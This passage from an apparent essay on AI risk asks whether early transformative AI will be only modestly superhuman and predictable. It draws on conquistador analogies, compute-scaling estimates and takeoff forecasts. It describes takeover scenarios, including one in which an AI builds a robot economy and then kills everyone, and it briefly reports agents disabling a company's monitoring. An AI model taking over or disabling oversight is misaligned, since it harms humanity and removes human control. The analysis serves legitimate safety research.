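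The technological gap in the Americas was arguably more than "modest", since the defenders had no steel, guns or cavalry. But Kokotajlo later read several histories of the conquests and reports in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

Critics of this kind of argument emphasise disease and local allies. AI Impacts gives these figures for the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in May 1521:

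| | Cortés's side | Aztec side |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish soldiers | About 1,000 | None |
| Local warriors | 80,000–200,000 | 80,000–300,000 |
| Boats | 13 | 400 |
| Cannons | 16 | None |

Only about 1% of Cortés's army was Spanish, so the two sides may have been similar in size. His most important allies, the Tlaxcalans, had already been thinking about rebelling. For them, this was a local war in which the Spanish were a useful addition. Kokotajlo can reply that recruiting such an army was itself a feat of diplomacy, but that is much less mysterious than a thousand men defeating an empire alone.

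Smallpox also swept through the region, killing people on all sides and causing chaos. Nobody in Mexico could have foreseen it, but the Spanish hadn't planned it either, so it isn't evidence about their intelligence. Disease doesn't explain Afonso's successes, because his opponents had lived with the same diseases as the Portuguese.

### What could the Aztecs and Incas have foreseen?

A strategy can be unforeseeable because the other side reasons better, knows something you don't, or has goals or customs you don't expect. Asking what would have removed the surprise can help distinguish these causes. More time to think might have been enough to make up for weaker reasoning, but missing facts or unfamiliar customs would have required more information.

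| What the invaders did | Why it was hard to foresee | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Used guns and horses | The defenders had never seen either | A demonstration |
| Seized the emperor at a supposedly peaceful meeting | The defenders didn't know how the Spanish had behaved elsewhere | News of earlier conquests |
| Recruited the empire's enemies | Probably not very hard, since the tensions already existed | An accurate view of local politics |
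| Betrayed their own allies after winning | The allies didn't know what the Spanish ultimately wanted | News from existing Spanish colonies |

Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor Atahualpa is the clearest case. Cortés had already taken the Aztec emperor hostage, so Pizarro didn't need to invent the tactic, and any Spaniard who had heard the story could have predicted he would use it. The Incas apparently doubted that so small a force would dare to try, which was reasonable given that they didn't know what had happened in Mexico. They wouldn't have needed great intelligence to use that information.

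Surprise also faded with experience. The Incas soon concluded that the Spanish were ordinary men, and later Inca armies, more used to horses, did better in open battle. But by then the Incas were in a much weaker position, so they learned to predict the invaders too late to save the empire.

The evidence about what the defenders were thinking is poor, because much of the surviving testimony comes from the conquerors. Gardiner warns in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers exoticised and infantilised the local people to justify the conquest, so stories of a superstitious emperor who couldn't understand what was happening deserve particular suspicion. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo expected, before reading the histories, to find that the Aztecs had overlooked the danger of a kidnapping, perhaps because prophecies distracted them, but the conquerors' testimony would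 be weak evidence for this.

A defeat does not prove that the losers failed to see it coming. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* points out that even with centuries of hindsight, it is very hard to say what the Aztecs should have done. Killing Cortés and his men might only have delayed defeat and provoked a worse retaliation. The Aztecs could have predicted some Spanish moves and still had no good reply, just as a chess player can see checkmate coming and be unable to stop it.

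I see little in these cases that requires the Spanish to have been better at reasoning. They had plans tested by experience, and their opponents had trouble reading their intentions because Spanish customs were unfamiliar. Humans and chimpanzees do differ in reasoning, but they also differ vastly in knowledge, so neither comparison isolates the effect of intelligence.

### The stick that kills

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use both comparisons in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to explain why they can't specify how a superintelligence would defeat us. As the technical writer Tom Johnson (2026) recounts in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, an Aztec warrior wouldn't have understood a Spanish gun, "a stick where they point it at you and you die". A person fighting a chimpanzee would win with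 tools the chimpanzee couldn't understand rather than stronger muscles.

They also compare the future to an ice cube in hot water. Anyone can predict that the ice will melt, even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. Vingean uncertainty likewise combines uncertain steps with a confident forecast of the result. We can be confident about ice because we have seen so much of it melt, and about Deep Blue because of its record of winning. We have no comparable record of conflicts between humans and superintelligences, so confidence about their outcome has to come from other arguments.

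The gun is a good example of strong uncontainability, since the warrior lacked the facts needed to see why pointing a stick could kill. But the Spanish soldier wasn't smarter than the warrior, and probably couldn't have invented a gun himself. To apply the example to AI, we have to assume that a system could gain a similar lead in knowledge through its own research and keep it secret until it was ready to act. The attack on HAWK shows that an AI system can discover a weakness that expert reviewers missed, though its discoverers announced it.

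*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics, according to its *Resources for Chapter 6*. Knowing those laws would let a forecaster rule out impossible technologies, but not the possible ones that nobody has thought of yet. An Aztec who knew the true limits of physics could have ruled out some weapons, but not the gun, which breaks no physical laws.

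Johnson finds this vagueness unconvincing. He also reports the philosopher William MacAskill's objection that evolution is a poor analogy for AI development, because developers can observe and shape a system as they build it. This would make surprises less likely if developers looked for the right things. The Aztecs, by contrast, could not inspect Spanish weapons before the ships arrived.

### Cases chosen for their outcomes

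We remember Cortés and Pizarro because they won. Pánfilo de Narváez, another Spanish commander of the period, had much the same technology and came from the same military culture, but people rarely cite him as a precedent. He landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, and only four members of his expedition are known to have survived.

Kokotajlo argues that three such spectacular successes, all by men from one small part of Europe within a few decades, can't be a coincidence. He also notes that there were few comparable empires for the conquistadors to fail against. His argument makes it plausible that the Spanish and Portuguese had some advantage, but we can't tell from it how often that advantage would have been enough.

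Suppose there were 50 expeditions, each with an independent 5% chance of bringing down a large state. The chance of at least two successes would be

1 − 0.95^50 − 50 × 0.05 × 0.95^49 = 0.72

or about 72%. A historian who studied only the successes might conclude that small forces usually win, although each had failed 19 times out of 20 on average.

Dramatic cases are still enough to refute the claim that such a takeover can never happen. Kokotajlo mainly disputes the belief that a conqueror must begin with more power than everyone else combined. For a planner who could not recover from even one defeat, a 5% chance may be reason enough to prepare. To estimate the chance, researchers would need to include the expeditions that starved, turned back or lost, and compare the allies, weapons and diseases involved. To learn how much of the danger came from surprise, they would also need to know what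 the defenders expected before each attack, but for most of these encounters nobody wrote that down.

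## Forecasts that early transformative AI will be only modestly superhuman

Some researchers expect the first transformative AI systems to have a much smaller lead over us than we have over chimpanzees. (Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution.) We would then meet agents slightly smarter than us before we met vastly smarter ones, and could use the time in between to prepare. The argument has four steps:

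1. AI becomes transformative at around human level, because systems that can do most skilled work would already change the world.
2. Progress is fairly continuous, so for a while the best systems have only a modest lead over us.
3. People can foresee most of the strategies of a system with a modest lead.
4. People can therefore use this period to study such systems and get ready for stronger ones.

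Paul Christiano is probably the best-known defender of continuous progress. In *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. His 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, added that AI would become useful for research, including alignment research, before it was catastrophically dangerous. Holden Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) considers how a company could use closely checked, roughly human-level systems to help make later ones safe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that capabilities won't jump suddenly when inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. However, the inputs could grow very fast, leaving little time to react.

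Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, makes the whole argument most clearly. It describes a transition period in which AI modestly exceeds human ability at almost all economically important tasks and "we can at least try to make predictions". The post predicts that this period will last years, if not decades, and will give people practice at managing systems that are smarter than them in some ways. Christiano and DeepMind rely more on testing systems and checking their work, which doesn't require anyone to predict the work beforehand.

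### How large is a modest lead?

I'll call a system modestly superhuman if it outperforms the best humans in most cognitive work by a margin comparable to the differences among humans. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to quantify such margins in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025).

Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a better algorithm lets a company match the results of a training run ten times as large, its effective compute has risen tenfold. Greenblatt guesses that once AI has fully automated an AI company's research, each tenfold rise from better algorithms would allow three times as many copies of the AI, make each copy 1.25 times as fast, and raise its ability by about 1.2 standard deviations.

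A standard deviation measures how widely people in a profession differ in ability. If ability follows a normal distribution, a profession with 2 million members looks like this:

| Standard deviations above the median | Rank |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th |
| 1 | About 300,000th |
| 2 | About 50,000th |
| 3 | 2,700th |
| 4 | 63rd |
| 5 | Slightly better than the best person |
| 6 | Best person in 500 such professions |
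| 7 | Best person in 400,000 such professions |

The best person is therefore about 5 standard deviations above the median. An AI system could be another 5 above that person and still count as modestly superhuman, since its lead would be no larger than that person's own lead over the median. But Greenblatt thinks human ability probably reaches its limits 7 to 9 standard deviations above the median, so a system at 10 would be better than any person ever likely to be born.

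Chess gives a rough idea of how these gaps affect prediction. The spread of Lichess ratings in McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's data implies a standard deviation of about 350 points. Greenblatt's 1.2 standard deviations would be about 420 points, which gives the stronger player an expected score of 92%. The networks imitating players 400 points apart chose the same move 74% of the time, so a predictor might foresee most of the stronger player's moves but still score only 8% against them. A lead of 5 standard deviations would be about 1,750 points, more than twice the widest gap those networks covered.

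### Where the estimate comes from

Greenblatt's figure comes mainly from tests on which people's scores are known. GPT-4, which had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, beat it by 1.2 standard deviations on the LSAT, a law school entrance exam, but by only 0.5 on the SAT, a college entrance exam. OpenAI's later models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the model before it by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and on a mathematics contest, and OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1.

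Other comparisons give larger gains. Greenblatt gets 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold rise based on the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, and 2 to 6 based on the correlation between human brain size and IQ. He says his own estimate has "huge error bars".

The tests are an imperfect guide to professional work, since a model could improve by a standard deviation on a law school exam without improving that much at running a research project. But the figures for o1 and o3 may understate the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. That increase was probably in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which was only one part of each model's training. If total compute rose by less than ten times, a full tenfold rise might add more than one standard deviation.

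The assumed distribution also greatly affects estimates at the top of the ability range. Greenblatt's alternative assumes that each tenfold rise improves an AI's rank by a factor of 20. Starting from a system as good as the tenth-best AI researcher, six tenfold rises would produce one about as good as the best researcher from 10 million Earths. If each Earth had 2 million researchers, that system would be about 7.4 standard deviations above the median, or 2.4 above our best researcher. If each rise instead added 1.2 standard deviations, the same six rises would put the system almost 7 above our best researcher.

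Greenblatt prefers the standard deviation model well beyond human level because he thinks the best Go program we could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Under the ranking model, that level would be much harder to reach. In other fields, though, being 6 standard deviations better than the best human may bring little benefit, just as the language models playing Counting-to-21 stopped improving once they had found the winning strategy.

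### How long the modest stage might last

Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute will rise tenfold six times in the first year after AI takes over AI research, compared with about 1.2 such rises in a recent ordinary year. If each rise adds 1.2 standard deviations, we can calculate how long a system would take to go from the level of the best human to 5 standard deviations above it.

| Tenfold rises per year | Gain per year, in standard deviations | Length of the modest stage |
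|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (recent ordinary rate) | 1.4 | 3.5 years |
| 2.4 (twice that rate) | 2.9 | 1.7 years |
| 6 (first year of full automation) | 7.2 | 8 months |

If each rise adds only 0.6 standard deviations, all these periods double. The table also assumes a steady rate, but AI that improves AI research could speed up progress.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates this feedback. Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland are among the people behind it. The model tracks five milestones:

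| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can replace all the human coders at a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Can fully automate AI research, with research taste matching the top human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Leads the company's top human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
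| Artificial Superintelligence | Leads the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

"Research taste" is the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. On Greenblatt's scale, artificial superintelligence would be about 10 standard deviations above the best humans. The modest stage would therefore begin around TED-AI and end well before superintelligence.

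Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly AI improves at research compared with how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI doubled the pace of research in six months, and each later doubling took 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings would take 19 months. If each took 1.2 times as long instead, they would take 13 years. In the model's median case in December 2025, improvements in research taste alone gave a ratio of 1.2. The ratio was below 1 in 38% of simulations. Growth in computing power would shorten the times in either case.

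Lifland adjusted the model's results for factors it left out. In December 2025, he gave a 30% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 60% chance within three. In an August interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), he put the median at two years but gave about a 20% chance of it taking more than ten. His median from an Automated Coder to TED-AI was about 1.25 years. His median dates for those two milestones were three years apart, which overstates the typical gap because both forecasts have long tails.

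The group's forecasts have changed a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the three forecasters' medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The August version of the model also included the time needed to train each new system, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

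Less than three months later, all the forecasters expected the harder milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, to arrive in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. If both happened in 2027, an AI that can automate AI research and one that matches top experts at nearly everything would arrive at most a year apart. These forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development.

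### Evidence that progress is speeding up

The main reason for the change was a November 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

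Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

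The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows a similar change. Epoch AI reports that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November, 5 points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a 5-point gain would have taken about four months.

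In August, the AI Futures Project had put the current level at 161 and the growth rate at 15 points a year, which would have given a score of 174 in about June 2027. One unusually good release can exaggerate a trend, and the index compares models with each other rather than with people. It is therefore better evidence that the modest stage could be short than that it has begun.

Others doubt that progress in AI research will carry over so quickly to everything else. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research but not about the step from automated AI research to TED-AI. That step may need data from other fields that AI companies can't collect quickly. Tadepalli also thinks that extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration at Anthropic.

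A different model, by ronbodkin (2026) in *AI Takeoff*, separates two kinds of research judgement. The first is knowing which results from small experiments will hold up at large scale, a skill AI systems can learn from feedback. The second is knowing whether an improvement on some measure has real value, which is much harder to test. If the second skill improves by only 0.5 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, the model predicts TED-AI in February 2029. If it improves by 3, as fast as the first skill, the model predicts June 2027.

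In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano could still be right that useful systems will come before overwhelmingly powerful ones. But if the useful systems come only months earlier, people may not have time to learn much from them.

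### A modest average can hide a large lead

The prediction step has a problem even if the modest stage lasts for years. Current AI systems are very uneven, and a system counts as TED-AI only when even its weaker skills match those of top experts. Suppose a system's abilities all improve at the same rate, but its best is 6 standard deviations ahead of its worst. When its worst ability reaches the level of the best human, its best will be 6 standard deviations above that level, so the system couldn't be modestly superhuman at everything.

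The unevenness could also grow. If the harder kind of judgement improves at the slower of ronbodkin's two rates, two years of progress at the 2025 pace would widen the gap between the two skills by another 5 standard deviations. Developers could see mediocre judgement about what is worth doing and wrongly infer that the system had no extraordinary abilities.

In the AI Futures Model, automated AI research comes before general expertise. The first system to have a large effect might therefore be far better than people at improving AI but worse at persuasion or running a business. Defenders who rely on the system being weak at those skills will need to know how quickly it is improving at them.

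A predictor can sometimes make up for less skill by thinking longer, but AI systems may also have more time to think. Greenblatt guesses that a company at the point of full automation could run about 20,000 copies of its AI, each working at 50 times human speed. That speedup includes a factor of 5 from faster thinking and a factor of 3 from working all hours, so each copy would have 15 times as much thinking time as a person.

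In Jones's experiments with Hex, 15 times as much search made up for a tenth of the training, a difference worth about 500 Elo points. If Hex were a good guide, an AI that was no better than us but thought for 15 times as long would have an expected score of about 95% against us. People could offset this advantage by making the AI wait while they check its work, or by using other AI systems to predict it. But waiting slows down a company that is trying to stay ahead of its competitors, and the other AI systems must be reliable and capable enough.

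The prediction step is therefore the weakest part of the argument. People may well be able to foresee most of a modestly superhuman system's actions, just as weaker chess players often choose the same moves as stronger players. But that doesn't show they could foresee the actions that matter most, which are likely to come from the system's strongest skills. Second Thoughts itself notes that AI can go from incompetent to highly competent at a task in a single generation, so even a good record of predicting one system could mislead people about the next.

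### Dangers that don't depend on surprise

Even if we could perfectly predict what AI systems would do, we might not be able to stop them if enough of them cooperated against us. Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems wouldn't need to be superintelligent to defeat humanity. The computing power used to train the first human-level system could be enough to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. A population that large could earn money, do research and acquire weapons by familiar methods.

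In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in 2025, an AI system takes over without hiding most of what it builds. It first directs people to build robots and factories, which then build more of both. The US and China let the robot economy expand in special zones because each fears falling behind. The AI waits until it no longer needs human help, then kills everyone. In the AXRP interview, Lifland says the scenario's point of no return comes in late 2027, more than two years before the takeover.

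The AI in that scenario is far more than modestly superhuman, but people wrote down its general strategy in advance. The governments in the story could also have seen the factories. They lose because they trust the AI and feel unable to stop competing, so a better forecast of its next move wouldn't necessarily have saved them.

Current systems seem to be low-risk mostly because of what they can't do. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

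If that judgement is right, today's low risk gives little reason to expect low risk from a modestly superhuman system, which would have fewer of the limitations that make current models safe. METR's review also came about three months after the situation it assessed, and that delay is worrying. At Greenblatt's rate of six tenfold rises a year, a system would gain about 1.8 standard deviations in that time, so a much stronger system might already be in use when a review appears.

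Greenblatt considers whether people could control such systems without help from trusted AI systems. He thinks systems 4 standard deviations above the human range might just barely be controllable with strict limits on their speed and number of copies and a great deal of human checking. He thinks people probably could not control systems 6 standard deviations above the range if millions of copies were running at 200 times human speed. These are guesses, but they suggest that a company could keep some control for longer by limiting a system's speed and number of copies, even if it can't predict the system well.

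### Would useful systems already be unpredictable?

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that people can get the help they need from systems that are still safely predictable. In *AGI Ruin*, the 2022 essay to which Christiano replied, Yudkowsky argued that nobody had named a task that would stop other AI systems from destroying the world and that an AI weak enough to be safe could do. He argued that an AI able to stop those systems would consider possibilities that people couldn't check and produce plans whose consequences they couldn't fully see.

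*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies similar reasoning to plans for having AI solve the alignment problem. People want an AI's help because they can't solve the problem themselves, so they can't predict the solution and may not be able to tell a good one from one that only looks good. If solving the problem takes an AI that understands minds and AI systems better than any human, that AI would also be capable enough to be dangerous.

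Christiano argues that the useful work does not have to come in one decisive step. He expects AI systems to generate ideas, find problems with proposals and suggest improvements, which can speed up research before any system can solve the whole problem. People can often check such contributions even if they could not have predicted them. For example, when an Anthropic model found a faster method for 3SUM, specialists understood it and soon developed a simpler one.

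But 3SUM had a precise definition, and its specialists could check a proof. Alignment research often lacks a test that settles whether an idea works, especially if the idea has to work on a system more capable than any that exists. No program can confirm that a new training method will make an AI trustworthy in the way that a proof checker can confirm a formal proof.

The number of suggestions also matters. Suppose that 20,000 copies each suggest one change to a company's systems per day, that 1% of the changes are harmful, and that reviewers catch 90% of the harmful ones. Twenty harmful changes would get through each day. That may be tolerable if each does only minor damage that people can repair. The reviewers would need to be far more reliable if a single change could disable the company's monitoring, as OpenAI's agents did on a small scale.

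The disagreement therefore depends on whether people can divide the work into pieces they can check and whose failures they can survive. Christiano's position doesn't require anyone to foresee each idea, so it could be right even if modestly superhuman systems are often surprising. But preventing a catastrophe might depend on a few ideas that nobody can evaluate, so Yudkowsky and Soares could be right even if most of the ideas are easy to predict.
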